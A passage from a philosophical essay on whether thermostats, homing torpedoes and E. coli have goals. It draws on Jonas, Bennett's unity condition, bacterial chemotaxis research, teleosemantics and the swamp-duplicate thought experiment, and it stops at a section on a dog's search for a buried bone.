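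Jonas had a further objection, which would apply even if the definition were perfect. According to Sachs (2023), in *Naturalized Teleology*, Jonas denied that cybernetics can explain purpose at all. When a human pilot steers a torpedo toward a ship, the purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is the pilot's instrument. If a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder replaces the pilot, Jonas argued, the regulator has no purpose of its own, since it is one more mechanical part, and it would make no sense for the purpose to pass suddenly to the torpedo as a whole. A torpedo that goes wide therefore misses *our* goal and not its own. Sachs explains that Jonas held feedback to be at best necessary for purpose, because it leaves out need, concern or interest. Jonas thought that living things have these because they must keep their metabolism going in order to exist.

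The fact that the regulator is only a part is weak evidence that it has no purpose, because a dog's cerebellum is only a part as well. The claim about the whole torpedo is more serious. One way to test it is to separate the torpedo's behaviour from what anyone wants. Suppose a navy is trying out a noise-making decoy, and everybody on board hopes the torpedo will swerve away from the ship and hit the decoy. The torpedo still steers toward the loudest noise, as it would in a real attack. The crew's aims determine whether it counts as having missed, but not the direction in which it corrects itself. Perhaps this direction is all that Rosenblueth and colleagues meant by an intrinsic purpose.

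If so, Jonas can accept it and still deny that the torpedo has a goal. The miswired thermostat supports him. It drives a room at 22 °C toward 45 °C as reliably as a correctly wired one keeps the room near 20 °C. This is a malfunction only because the people in the room are too hot, not because of anything in the device itself. Tugby argues in *Teleology* that functions ultimately depend on goals. The metal strip that bends with the temperature has a function in the thermostat, but the householder's goal of a comfortable room is enough to give it one.

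### Signals and forces

Jonas conceded that a signal steers the torpedo, whereas a force pulls a falling stone or an iron filing. This matters for the comparison with the top because, without some such distinction, it would be hard to deny that the marble in its bowl is a case of negative feedback, since gravity pushes the marble back harder the further it is from the bottom.

The magnet's pull moves the filing directly, but the noise of the ship's engines only makes a sensor in the torpedo vibrate. The sensor changes the angle of the rudder, and the torpedo's own motor drives it toward the ship. The connection between the noise and the turn depends on how somebody has built the torpedo. If an engineer crosses the wires to the rudder, the same noise will make the torpedo turn away from ships. The electrician's mistake in the living room is another example of this. A plain iron filing has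 nothing in it that anyone could rewire to make it move away from a magnet.

A signal alone isn't enough, since a finger on a light switch also sends one, and the lamp doesn't respond to whether the room has become bright. The thermostat and the torpedo also have a feedback loop, in which the machine's action changes the signal it receives next. The top has no such loop. This is a real difference in kind, although it may be much smaller than the difference between the top and the dog.

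### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, another philosopher, went through the 1943 classification almost line by line. It defined behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, notes that an object standing still would then be behaving whenever the things around it moved. A lamp post, for example, would be behaving whenever traffic passed it. This does little harm to the classification, since the next division would exclude the lamp post as passive.

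Taylor's stronger objection concerns how one identifies a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues had called behaviour purposeful if it may be *interpreted* as directed to a goal, and admitted that this was vague. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. For example, an observer who knew nothing of wars could say that the torpedo's goal was to reach a ship, to reach a loud noise, or to blow itself up, and each would fit a successful run equally well.

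In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor emphatically objected to nearly everything in their earlier paper. They defended their position and made it more precise. They held that for purpose to be useful to science, an observer must be able to recognise it from behaviour, without speculating about the nature of the thing that behaves.

Taylor accepted that this removed some of the difficulties, and he also accepted their criticism that he had offered no account of purpose himself. But he pointed out that people do not discover their own purposes by watching their own behaviour. Someone walking to the kitchen for a glass of water knows what the walk is for before taking a step. He then explained purposive behaviour by desires and beliefs, using "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even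 if he had never thought about it.

On Taylor's account, the torpedo has no purpose because it has no desires or beliefs. That seems right, but the account helps less with the dog, because someone who asks about the dog's purposes is asking whether it wants a bone and believes the bone is at the end of the garden. Rosenblueth and Wiener were at least looking for a test that one could apply without already knowing the answer.

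### When there is no target

The 1943 paper's test has trouble with searches that fail, because the feedback it requires consists of "signals from the goal". In 1959 Israel Scheffler, a philosopher of science, asked what happens when the object of the search does not exist or is not where the searcher is looking. A cat crouching at a mousehole long after the mouse has gone seems to be waiting for a mouse, but it is receiving no signals from one.

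The thermostat suggests a partial reply. When the heater comes on at 19 °C, the warm room it will produce doesn't exist yet, so the thermostat can't be getting signals from it. The thermostat measures the room's current temperature and compares it with a setting. The phrase "signals from the goal" was therefore careless. A feedback system needs a reading of the present and an internal reference to compare it with, and neither requires the goal to exist.

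This works well for a goal like warmth, which is a state the machine brings about. It works less well for a goal like catching a ship, which involves a particular object. Suppose a crew fires the torpedo into an empty sea. Its mechanism reduces the angle between its heading and the loudest noise, but without any noise there is no angle to reduce. If its designers designed it to circle when it detects nothing, it may do so until its fuel runs out. An onlooker would say that it was hunting for a ship, even though no gap between the torpedo and a ship is controlling anything while it circles.

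A defender could point out that the torpedo *would* turn toward a ship if there were one, but it would also turn toward a decoy or a loud enough recording of a waterfall. So its behaviour in other circumstances doesn't show that the missing thing is a ship. The same problem arises for the dog that digs where a neighbour has already taken the bone, unless there is evidence that something in the dog stands for the bone while it is gone.

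### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett applies his test of successful prediction even to the thermostat. Taking the intentional stance toward a system means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to act accordingly. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) sets out how the stance would explain a thermostat closing its switch at noon, which is that it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch was the way to raise it.

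Applied to the torpedo, the stance seems to solve the problem of the missing target, since a thing can want what isn't there. It also gives a fairly permissive answer to Taylor's question about which goal the torpedo has, namely whichever one gives the best predictions. But both answers depend on describing the torpedo as having beliefs and desires, and it is not obvious that this description is justified.

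Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's control box, connected to other devices, would regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing in the box itself makes its "beliefs" about temperature. He then imagined the thermostat gradually acquiring more ways of detecting cold and more ways of dealing with it. As its connections with the room become richer, the same insides could do fewer other jobs, and there is more reason to say that its states are about the room's temperature. Dennett thought that no clear line separates a thermostat from a system with genuine beliefs.

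For the plain thermostat, the stance doesn't even give the best predictions. Someone told that the thermostat in the invented room wants it to be 20 °C would expect the heater to come on once the room cooled to 19.5 °C. Someone who knows only that the switch closes at 19 °C and opens at 21 °C would correctly expect the heater to stay off.

### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett sided with Dennett, but he thought the intentional stance needed a rule about when to use it. Chemistry and physics explain any single movement more deeply and exactly than talk of wants does, so there must be some reason not to always prefer them. The reason can't be that some animal movements have no physical explanation, since hardly anyone still believes that. Not knowing the physical explanation is a poor excuse, and simply choosing to talk about wants doesn't justify doing so.

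Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, gives a better reason, which is that we can see patterns in behaviour when we describe it in terms of goals. An animal may get its food by running, digging, climbing, leaping or keeping still, and may find it through many different sights, sounds and smells. In each case, it does what it thinks will get it food. A physiologist could explain every one of these episodes, but would probably find no single mechanism that they share and that the animal's other behaviour lacks. Describing the episodes in terms of food also lets us make predictions that we otherwise couldn't, such as that the animal will go after a particular rabbit *somehow*.

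Bennett makes this a requirement, which he calls the unity condition. A system has thoughts and goals only if a single goal-based account covers some class of its behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. His thermostat keeps a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Its switch closes whenever the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70, and this one mechanistic generalisation covers everything the thermostat does without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. Bennett concludes that, strictly speaking, it is false to say the thermostat has a goal, even if philosophers can learn something from talking about it that way.

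Whether a system meets the condition depends on how one counts mechanisms, and Bennett counts them by kinds of stimulus and kinds of movement. If the stimuli are all of one sensory kind and the movements all of one motor kind, there is one mechanism, even if a few quantities vary within each kind. The homing torpedo therefore has only one. It detects noises from various directions and turns its rudder by various amounts, but a short formula relates the direction to the rudder's turn. A creature that waved its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detected a certain chemical in the water would also fail the condition, even though it is alive.

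Bennett supports the condition with the example of a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. We readily say that the chameleon wants the fly, but Bennett expects that thoughtful people would decide this was a mistake if they learned that a simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explained the whole performance. Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal may have only one way of catching flies and still intend to catch them. Bennett replies that an animal with only one kind of movement still satisfies the condition if it responds to many different kinds of clue. If a single kind of stimulus always sets off a single kind of movement, he says, few people would feel sure that the animal was thinking about flies. He can't prove this, since it is an appeal to what people would say, but his conclusion about the chameleon seems plausible.

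Donald Davidson worried that on this view a creature could lose its thoughts because scientists discovered how it worked. Bennett answers that having thoughts depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anybody knows about it. The chameleon in his example had no wants before the discovery either.

The unity condition also excludes Bedau's absurdly elaborate pendulum. Bennett requires variety with something in common, not just complexity. The pendulum's causes are complicated, but they don't give it a variety of ways to return to rest that only a goal could unify.

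A system can meet Bennett's standard to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose the thermostat were replaced with a controller that could detect an open window through a camera, detect people's spoken complaints about the cold, and respond by shutting the window, drawing the curtains, lighting a stove or ordering more fuel. By Bennett's standard, each addition strengthens the case that the controller wants the room to be warm. He accepts this kind of result, since he says his condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts. Jonas would reply that the controller needs warmth no more than the old thermostat did. We can use Bennett's condition to decide when it is justified to speak of a system's goals, but not whether anything is at stake for the system.

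Bennett also addresses the missing target by explaining how an animal's surroundings can mislead it. An animal makes a mistake about food if, given its senses, its surroundings are relevantly similar to ones in which it could get food, and if it moves in a way that would probably have got it food there. Nothing has to come from the absent food. We could say in the same way that the torpedo mistook the decoy for a ship, but we don't have to mention ships to explain the turn. There was a noise to the left, and the torpedo turned left. We would need the comparison with real ships only if the torpedo responded to several different signs of a ship that had nothing else in common.

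### Four answers for the two machines

The thermostat and the torpedo have flexible means only in a limited sense. The thermostat makes up for an open window by running the heater for longer, and the torpedo can reach a ship along any number of curves. But if the heater breaks down, the thermostat does nothing but keep its switch closed as the room gets colder. If a breakwater lies between the torpedo and the noise, the torpedo runs into it, much as James's filings press against the card.

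It is harder to say whether these machines can make errors about what is absent, because engineers already use "error" for the gap between a feedback system's reading and its setting. In a thermostat, that gap just means the room is cold, not that the thermostat has made a mistake. If a child holds a lit match under the thermostat, the heater stays off while the room gets colder. The reading misleads anyone who relies on it for the room's temperature, but the thermostat has responded to its warm metal strip as it always does, and nothing in it marks the reading as false. The same is true of a torpedo that hits a decoy. Both machines have a reference state, which the slow clock lacked, but they still go wrong only by their users' standards.

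The thermostat and the torpedo don't own their goals either, at least in any sense Jonas would recognise. A householder chooses the setting on the dial, and a navy chooses what the torpedo homes in on. The direction in which the machines correct themselves does belong to them, and it stays the same whatever anyone wants at the time.

The thermostat and the torpedo also can't recombine anything in thought. The thermostat sorts temperatures into "too cold" and "warm enough", but "too cold" only closes a switch. The thermostat can't combine that category with anything else, for example to think that the garden is cold too.

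## A bacterium swimming toward food

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long that lives in the human gut, uses feedback to find food, much as a homing torpedo uses it to find a ship. The bacterium starves if it never finds food, whereas a torpedo that never finds a ship runs out of fuel and sinks but is no worse off. The bacterium is therefore a good case for asking whether being alive gives a system goals.

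### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating about six helical filaments, each with its own motor in the cell wall. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curving path, called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments work separately and the cell jerks about on the spot, which is called a tumble. The cell then sets off again in a more or less random direction. Runs last about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second (Berg, 1988, *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*).

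Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells in three dimensions in 1972. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces one of their tracks, from a cell in a liquid with no gradient to follow. The cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at a mean speed of 21.2 micrometres a second, or about ten body lengths a second. Its longest run lasted 3.57 seconds. A mutant that could not respond to chemicals swam for 7.2 seconds in a single run.

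Each tumble points the cell in a new direction largely by chance, so it cannot steer toward sugar even when there is more on one side of it than on the other. But runs toward more sugar last longer than they would if the sugar were evenly spread, while runs toward less sugar last about as long. Over many runs, the cell therefore drifts toward the sugar. Biologists call such movement along a chemical gradient chemotaxis.

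Berg describes a simulation that follows these rules. A hundred simulated cells, each swimming for ten minutes, drifted up the gradient at an average of 1.7 micrometres a second, about 8% of their swimming speed. In the track he shows, most of the progress came in two long runs. No rule in the program turns a cell toward the attractant, yet Berg writes that anyone watching such a track on a screen gets the impression of a bloodhound following a scent. That impression is therefore no better evidence of intention than the one people get from watching Heider and Simmel's moving shapes.

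### A memory four seconds long

To lengthen the right runs, the cell needs some sign that it is heading toward more sugar. Comparing the concentration at its front with that at its back would be hard, as Macnab and Koshland (1972) calculated in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. In one gradient that bacteria follow easily, the concentrations at the two ends of a cell differ by only one part in 10,000. In a dilute solution there might be only 60 molecules of attractant near each end, and chance alone would typically change that number by about eight. Berg adds that a swimming cell always absorbs more molecules in front than behind, so the comparison would indicate more sugar ahead whichever way the cell swam.

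Macnab and Koshland tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time instead. They mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, with a solution of serine, an amino acid that attracts the cells. Within about a fifth of a second, the serine concentration around the cells rose from zero to 0.76 millimolar. It was then the same everywhere, so a cell comparing its two ends would have found no difference. But the cells swam unusually smoothly and, after some changes in concentration, took as long as five minutes to return to normal. When the concentration dropped suddenly from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled repeatedly for about 12 seconds. Cells kept at a steady concentration, high or low, swam normally.

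In a blind test of 15 cases, two observers could tell from the swimming alone whether the concentration had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Macnab and Koshland concluded that bacteria have a rudimentary "memory", meaning that they retain and use information about past events.

Later experiments measured its span in *E. coli*. Researchers stuck a cell to a glass surface by the stub of one filament, so that the motor turned the whole cell, and released a brief pulse of aspartate, another attractant, beside it. Anticlockwise rotation became more likely for about a second and then less likely than usual for about three. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) concludes that the cell gives a positive weight to the past second and a negative weight to the three seconds before it. The two weights balance, so to a rough approximation

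signal = (average concentration over the last second) − (average over the three seconds before)

Suppose the readings over four seconds, in invented units, are 10, 11, 12 and 13. The signal is 13 − 11 = 2, and the run is likely to continue. If all four readings are 13, the signal is zero. If they fall from 13 to 10, the signal is −2, which the cell largely ignores. Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist" for this reason.

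The two averages are centred about two seconds apart, and the cell swims about 40 micrometres in that time. In the gradient that Macnab and Koshland considered, swimming that far increases the difference in concentration from one part in 10,000 to about one part in 500. A much longer memory would help little, because water molecules knock the cell off course by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds.

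The memory consists of small chemical tags, called methyl groups, on the receptors that detect the attractant. When attractant binds to the receptors, tumbling becomes less likely almost at once. More slowly, one enzyme adds tags that cancel this effect, and another removes them when the concentration falls. So the number of tags lags a few seconds behind the concentration and serves as a record of the recent past. Mutants without the two enzymes respond to the past second much as normal cells do, but *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* reports that they do not compare it with the seconds before.

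Researchers still use this model. The 1,000 simulated bacteria in *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* have a memory four times as long as an average run, and they respond only to changes in concentration. However, *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients to direct chemotaxis on surfaces* reports that some bacteria that crawl over surfaces compare concentrations across their own length. These bacteria move far more slowly than a swimming *E. coli* and can follow a gradient without relying on a comparison over time.

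*E. coli* differs from a thermostat because it compares the current concentration of food with its own recent reading, not with a fixed setting. It has no target concentration, so it keeps running and tumbling even in the richest spot. Minsky would have required a description of the goal, but if the bacterium has a goal, nothing in the cell describes it.

### Sugar that the cell cannot use

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler asked whether *E. coli* detects its attractants themselves or the energy it gets from them. He put a thin tube of a chemical into a suspension of bacteria, waited an hour and counted the bacteria inside the tube. According to his results, which Lecuit reproduces, about 194,000 more bacteria entered a tube of serine than would have wandered in anyway. *E. coli* breaks serine down into pyruvate and readily uses that too, but pyruvate attracted none. Glycerol, which the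 bacteria can live on, did not attract them either.

Adler also tested mutants that lacked three enzymes needed to digest the sugar galactose. They still swam toward it. The main difference was that normal bacteria gathered in the greatest numbers at a somewhat higher concentration, perhaps because they were eating the galactose and so changing the gradient. Adler, Hazelbauer and Dahl (1973), in *Chemotaxis Toward Sugars in Escherichia coli*, later listed D-fucose among the sugars that attract the bacteria most effectively. D-fucose resembles galactose, but *E. coli* can't use it as food.

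The mutants' receptors responded to galactose, and galactose was there. Swimming to it was a mistake only if the mutants were supposed to be finding food, and that expectation might be only the biologist's. If so, the mutant would be in the same position as the slow clock. To show that the bacterium falls short of a standard of its own, we need an account of where such a standard comes from. Philosophers have offered two main accounts, one based on what an organism needs to stay alive and the other on what its ancestors did.

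### What a living thing needs

Jonas, who denied that the torpedo had a goal, thought that goals originate in metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts by remaining the same piece of matter, an organism lasts only by constantly replacing its matter while keeping its form. This gives it a kind of freedom, since it isn't tied to particular atoms, but it also gives it needs, because it dies if the exchange stops. Jonas thought that an organism is therefore concerned with its own existence, and that food is good for it whether or not anyone is watching.

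Many scientists would object that biology has no place for purposes. According to *Projection or encounter?* (Hverven and Netland, 2021), Jonas answered that modern science excluded purposes as a rule of method, not because it had discovered that there were none. He also argued that anyone who tries to persuade others that purposes are unreal is acting for a purpose. And since humans evolved from other organisms, he thought it implausible that only humans have purposes.

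These arguments don't show that a bacterium has purposes. The point about method removes an objection but gives no reason to believe in natural purposes. The point about persuasion shows at most that people have purposes, as Hverven and Netland acknowledge. The appeal to evolution makes it likely that some other animals have them too, but evolution also produces traits that distant ancestors lacked, such as eyes. The case for purposes in bacteria therefore depends almost entirely on metabolism.

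The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made the idea more precise in the 1970s. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes make both the components that carry them out and the boundary that holds those components together. A cell's enzymes, for example, help build its membrane, which keeps the enzymes close enough to work. A candle flame helps keep itself going by melting its wax, but it doesn't make its wick.

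The philosopher Evan Thompson, in *Mind in Life* (2007), applied this to bacteria swimming toward sugar. A sugar molecule is food only in relation to an organism that can use it to keep itself going, so no chemist could find out that it is food by examining the molecule alone. On this view, the organism's way of living gives some of its surroundings a significance they would not otherwise have.

Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone can't explain why one situation is better than another for a cell that survives both, because a cell either continues to produce itself or it doesn't. He added a requirement he called adaptivity. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that would bring it closer to the limits of what it can survive from those that would move it away from them, and it acts to prevent the dangerous ones. Hverven and Netland describe this as a step from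 an organism that produces itself to one that has a point of view from which things matter.

A normal *E. coli* in a sugar gradient seems adaptive in this sense, since it moves toward what keeps it alive. But Adler's mutants are a problem for the self-maintenance account. Their swimming responded to galactose, although it did nothing to keep them alive, and normal bacteria did not swim toward glycerol, which would have fed them. The state of the receptors controls the tumbling, not how close the cell is to starving. Swimming toward attractants does usually help *E. coli* survive, and one could defend the account on that basis. But the obvious explanation for why the receptors match the cell's needs as well as they do is natural selection.

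In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) offer a stricter version of the self-maintenance account. They do not think returning to a preferred state makes something an agent, but they are also dissatisfied with treating agency as something life simply has. They distinguish four conditions that other accounts often treat as one.

A system is *autonomous* if it regenerates the structures that direct its own processes, such as enzymes and membranes, while matter passes through it. It is *goal-directed* if its activity tends to keep it viable. It is an *agent* if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. It is *open-ended* if it can rebuild the variables and standards that define its future viability. A system can in principle meet some of these conditions without the others, so an autonomous or goal-directed system need not be an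 agent.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also emphasise time. An organism's structures act, decay and get replaced at different rates, so a snapshot could not show that the organism maintains itself. By their conditions, *E. coli* is clearly autonomous and very probably goal-directed. Whether it is an agent depends on how strictly anticipation is defined. The bacterium continues a run because the last second was better than the previous three, so it does use the past as a guide to the next few seconds, but perhaps only as a thermostat with a slow sensor might.

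López-Díaz and Gershenson are more cautious than Jonas about the difference between organisms and machines. An organism's parts, unlike a thermostat's, serve the system that keeps them working, but López-Díaz and Gershenson do not treat this difference as enough on its own to separate every organism from every possible machine.

### What its ancestors did

Every normal heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Ruth Millikan explained the difference by history in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Hearts exist today because their pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, while the noise contributed nothing. On this account, a thing's natural function is an effect that explains why selection preserved the thing.

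This explains how something can have a function that it fails to perform. A diseased heart that hardly pumps is still supposed to pump, because of what its predecessors did. Millikan and Fred Dretske both used such functions to explain how an inner state can be about something and be wrong about it. Roughly, a state represents whatever it was selected to correspond to or indicate, and it misrepresents when the correspondence fails. Besides natural selection, learning can preserve a state because of its effects, and perhaps so can the training of an AI system.

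Researchers on the origin of life are also divided between history and self-maintenance. Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, contrasts an evolutionary view of life across generations with an autonomy view of how a cell keeps itself going in the present. He thinks the evolutionary view neglects how an individual cell is organised. Both views seem partly right about *E. coli*. Its metabolism explains why sugar is good for it now, and its ancestry explains why it has receptors that respond to sugar.

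### Bacteria that follow a magnet

Some bacteria that live in water contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals, called magnetosomes, which align the cell with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward toward magnetic north, so a bacterium swimming north along it also swims down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which would kill the bacteria in the philosophers' example. Related bacteria in the southern hemisphere swim toward magnetic south, which also takes them down.

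Dretske used these bacteria in his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation". A southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims south along the field lines, up into water that will kill it. An ordinary bar magnet could also lure a northern bacterium to its death. The magnetosome seems to represent the direction of safe water and, in these cases, to misrepresent it.

Dretske did not think this followed. We could describe the magnetosome's function as indicating where there is less oxygen, or equally as indicating the direction of the magnetic field. By the second description, it works perfectly in both hemispheres and even beside the bar magnet. The bacterium dies because following the field no longer takes it to safe water, not because it has misread the field. Dretske saw no good reason to prefer the more generous oxygen description, since the magnetosome responds only to magnetism.

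Dretske thought, much as Bennett did, that an organism must be able to detect the same thing in more than one way before it can be wrong about it. Even if an animal recognises a predator by its smell, shape or call, someone could say that it merely represents "this smell or that shape or that call". Dretske replied that an animal that can learn new signs of the predator has no fixed list of signs, so no such description would stay correct. The magnetic bacterium detects only one kind of signal and doesn't learn.

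Millikan disagreed in her 1989 paper "Biosemantics". She thought Dretske should have looked at what uses the magnetosome's pull instead of what produces it. The parts of the cell that propel it need the pull to point toward water without oxygen. The pull would work just as well if it pointed there by accident rather than because of the Earth's magnetic field. For Millikan, the pull represents the direction of oxygen-free water, so a southern bacterium in the North Atlantic misrepresents where that water is.

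The same disagreement applies to Adler's mutants. A long run helped the ancestors of *E. coli* when it led to more food. On Millikan's approach, the signal that prolongs the run therefore represents something like "more food this way", and for the mutants this is false. On Dretske's approach, we could say the signal indicates only that the galactose concentration has risen, which is true.

Millikan's answer explains why the error matters to the bacterium, but it is less clear that it identifies exactly one content. The propelling parts also need the water ahead to be cool enough to live in and free of poison, yet it seems odd to say that the magnetosome represents all of this. Millikan could treat these conditions as background that stayed much the same during selection. But by that reasoning the slope of the Earth's field was also background, and leaving the slope out of the content made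 Dretske's simpler description look adequate.

Real magnetic bacteria don't fit the example exactly. In 2006 Simmons, Bazylinski and Edwards reported south-seeking bacteria in a northern pond, and many species use small amounts of oxygen. The philosophical problem remains, because it applies to any organism relying on a cue that usually, but not always, leads to what it needs.

### A dog made by lightning

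If functions depend on history, something with no history should have no functions. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate walked home and seemed to greet his friends. Davidson denied that it could recognise anyone or have any thoughts, because it had never met anyone or had any other contact with the world. His argument did not rely on the duplicate's lack of a history of natural selection, but the case also tests theories that explain functions by natural selection.

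Suppose the lightning makes a duplicate of the dog instead, and leaves the original alive. The duplicate trots to the end of the garden and digs up the bone that the original buried. On the history account, the duplicate's heart isn't for pumping, because selection didn't produce it, and its brain states don't represent a bone. The account therefore implies that the duplicate wasn't looking for anything, although the original would have been, with the same cells and the same movements.

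Millikan accepted this consequence. She had written in 1984 that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs, intentions, fears or hopes, because its evolutionary history would be wrong. She argued that her theory described what thoughts are, not what people ordinarily call thoughts. Similarly, someone who knew no chemistry might call any clear, drinkable liquid water, but a liquid made of another substance would not be water. Dretske also accepted that a duplicate would lack thoughts at first, though on his view it could acquire beliefs as it learned.

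He made the idea less strange by imagining that lightning in a scrapyard assembled a duplicate of his car. If the duplicate's fuel needle did not move when someone filled the tank, it would be hard to say that the gauge was broken, since nothing had ever given the needle the job of showing the fuel level.

Critics reply that the duplicate dog is different. If its heart began to flutter, a vet would treat it just as she would the original's, and the duplicate would die if she did nothing. The duplicate's brain also moves its legs toward the bone exactly as the original's does. If the original digs because of what it believes, but an identical brain without beliefs produces the same digging, it is hard to see what the belief contributes. Jerry Fodor, whose own theory of content did not depend on history, held that such a duplicate would plainly have thoughts.

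A defender of the history account can answer that beliefs explain why the dog has a brain that produces this digging. That is a worthwhile explanation, but it isn't the one people usually want when they ask why the dog is digging now. On this point the critics seem to be right. The comparison with water shows that ordinary judgement could be wrong about the duplicate, but it gives no independent reason to think that history defines thoughts.

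The self-maintenance account gives a much more natural answer about the duplicate's body. Its heart supplies blood to muscles and organs that in turn keep the heart alive, so the heart has a function whatever its origin. Food is good for the duplicate and poison is bad for it. López-Díaz and Gershenson think that self-maintenance takes time, so they might say that the dog doesn't strictly maintain itself in its first instant, before it has replaced anything. But it would start to do so within moments for some parts and within days for others, even though it has no ancestors.

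The account is less helpful about the duplicate's mind. It implies that a bone would be good for a hungry duplicate, but not that any state of its brain is about the bone at the end of the garden. The duplicate never saw that bone, and would have gone to the same place if a neighbour had taken the bone away. To explain how a brain state could be about the bone, a defender would have to add something about how brain states guide the search, which metabolism alone doesn't supply.

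The origin of life raises a less fanciful version of the problem. The first simple cells on Earth, or the chemical compartments that preceded them, must at some point have had parts that had not been selected for what they did. Suppose a compartment survived because its membrane happened to let in useful molecules and keep out harmful ones. On the history account, this first membrane had no function, but the same membrane in the compartment's later descendants did. On the self-maintenance account, the first membrane had a function as soon as it helped to sustain the system that sustained it.

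### Too simple to represent anything?

It might still be a mistake to credit any bacterium with representations. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), Fodor worried that if philosophers credited paramecia, which are single-celled pond organisms, with representations, they would have to credit thermostats with them too. He looked for a principled way to distinguish systems that have representations from those that don't.

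Fodor's answer depended on which properties an organism can respond to. Some properties, such as brightness or temperature, figure in laws of nature, and a suitable physical detector can respond to them directly. Being a crumpled shirt figures in no law of physics or chemistry, so a person can notice a crumpled shirt only by detecting other properties, such as colour and shape, and inferring from them what the thing is. Fodor held that this inference needs representations, and that paramecia never make it because they respond only to properties that figure in laws.

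Adler's results suggest that *E. coli* is on the same side of Fodor's line as paramecia. The bacteria respond to whether a molecule fits their receptors, which is a matter of chemistry, and not to whether it is food. They ignore pyruvate, which they can use, and approach D-fucose, which they can't. One might object that a coin-operated machine responds to coins, although no law of nature mentions coins. Fodor could answer that the machine responds only to weight and size, but people also respond to shirts only through light and touch. So the difference he wants must lie in the inference between detection and response, not in the properties alone.

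Tyler Burge set a different lower limit in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He distinguished perceiving from merely registering a stimulus. Perception involves what psychologists call constancies, the abilities to pick out the same feature of the world when its effects on the senses change. For example, white paper looks white in both sunshine and shade, although it sends much less light to the eye in the shade. Burge thought that a system without constancies responds to stimulation but does not represent a world beyond that stimulation.

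*E. coli* discounts the general level of an attractant, but one experiment that Berg describes suggests that this is not a constancy. In 1974 Brown and Berg used an enzyme to produce glutamate, an attractant, throughout a liquid containing bacteria. The concentration rose everywhere at once, so no direction was better than any other, and the bacteria lengthened their runs in every direction. Their receptors registered the change, but their behaviour was the same whether they were swimming into richer water or the water was getting richer around them.

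Burge also objected more generally to Millikan that natural selection favors whatever helps an organism survive and reproduce, and a state can do that without being accurate. A rabbit that flees from every rustle is usually wrong about predators but may live longer because it flees. Being false is therefore not the same as failing to serve a biological function. Millikan could agree that selection doesn't favor accuracy for its own sake, but reply that the rabbit's alarm still represents a predator because it helps only when there is one.

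Who is right about bacteria depends partly on how we define representation. Millikan has described a way in which the magnetosome could qualify under a broad definition. But saying that an *E. coli* represents food adds nothing to the explanation of how it swims, and in that respect Burge has the better case. We can predict when the cell will tumble from its comparison of the last second with the previous three, without mentioning food. We need to mention food only when we ask why bacteria have this mechanism or whether it is serving them well.

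### *E. coli* and the four questions

*E. coli* has slightly more flexible means than the torpedo. If a barrier stops it from climbing a gradient, the concentration around it no longer rises, so its runs return to their usual length within a few seconds. One of the next tumbles may then send it along the barrier or away from it. It could eventually get past, unlike the torpedo at the breakwater. But its only way of dealing with any obstacle is to try another direction at random.

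Whether a bacterium can be wrong about something absent depends on what, if anything, its signal represents, which is disputed. The mutants swam toward galactose that could not feed them, and Brown and Berg's bacteria prolonged their runs when there was nothing richer ahead. For Millikan, these could be real errors by a standard that comes from the bacterium's ancestry, whereas for Burge they are only responses that did no good. *E. coli* also does not keep pursuing a particular thing that has disappeared, because its record of the sugar lasts only a few seconds after the sugar is gone.

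The bacterium has a much stronger claim to a goal of its own than the top, the thermostat or the torpedo. Nobody set the goal for it, as a householder does for a thermostat or a navy for a torpedo, and it dies if it gets too little of what it needs. The claim is stronger for the whole cell than for its swimming, because its receptors lead it to some things it can't use and past others it could use.

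*E. coli* shows no sign of recombination in thought. It has separate receptors for several kinds of attractant, but they all act on the same motors. Lecuit reproduces a study of 40 mutants that swam normally but made none of the rings that normal bacteria form as they follow different nutrients outward across a plate. Adler thought such mutants were defective at a stage that the receptors share. Serine and galactose both make a run longer, and the cell makes no further use of the difference between them.

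## A dog searching for a hidden bone

A dog goes back to a bone it buried the day before, whereas *E. coli* loses its record of sugar within seconds. But the dog may not need memory to do this, because the ground above a bone probably smells of bone, and the dog could find the spot by walking wherever the smell grew stronger. To show that the dog is searching for the bone, and not just following a gradient as the bacterium does, we need evidence of behavior that a gradient would not explain.

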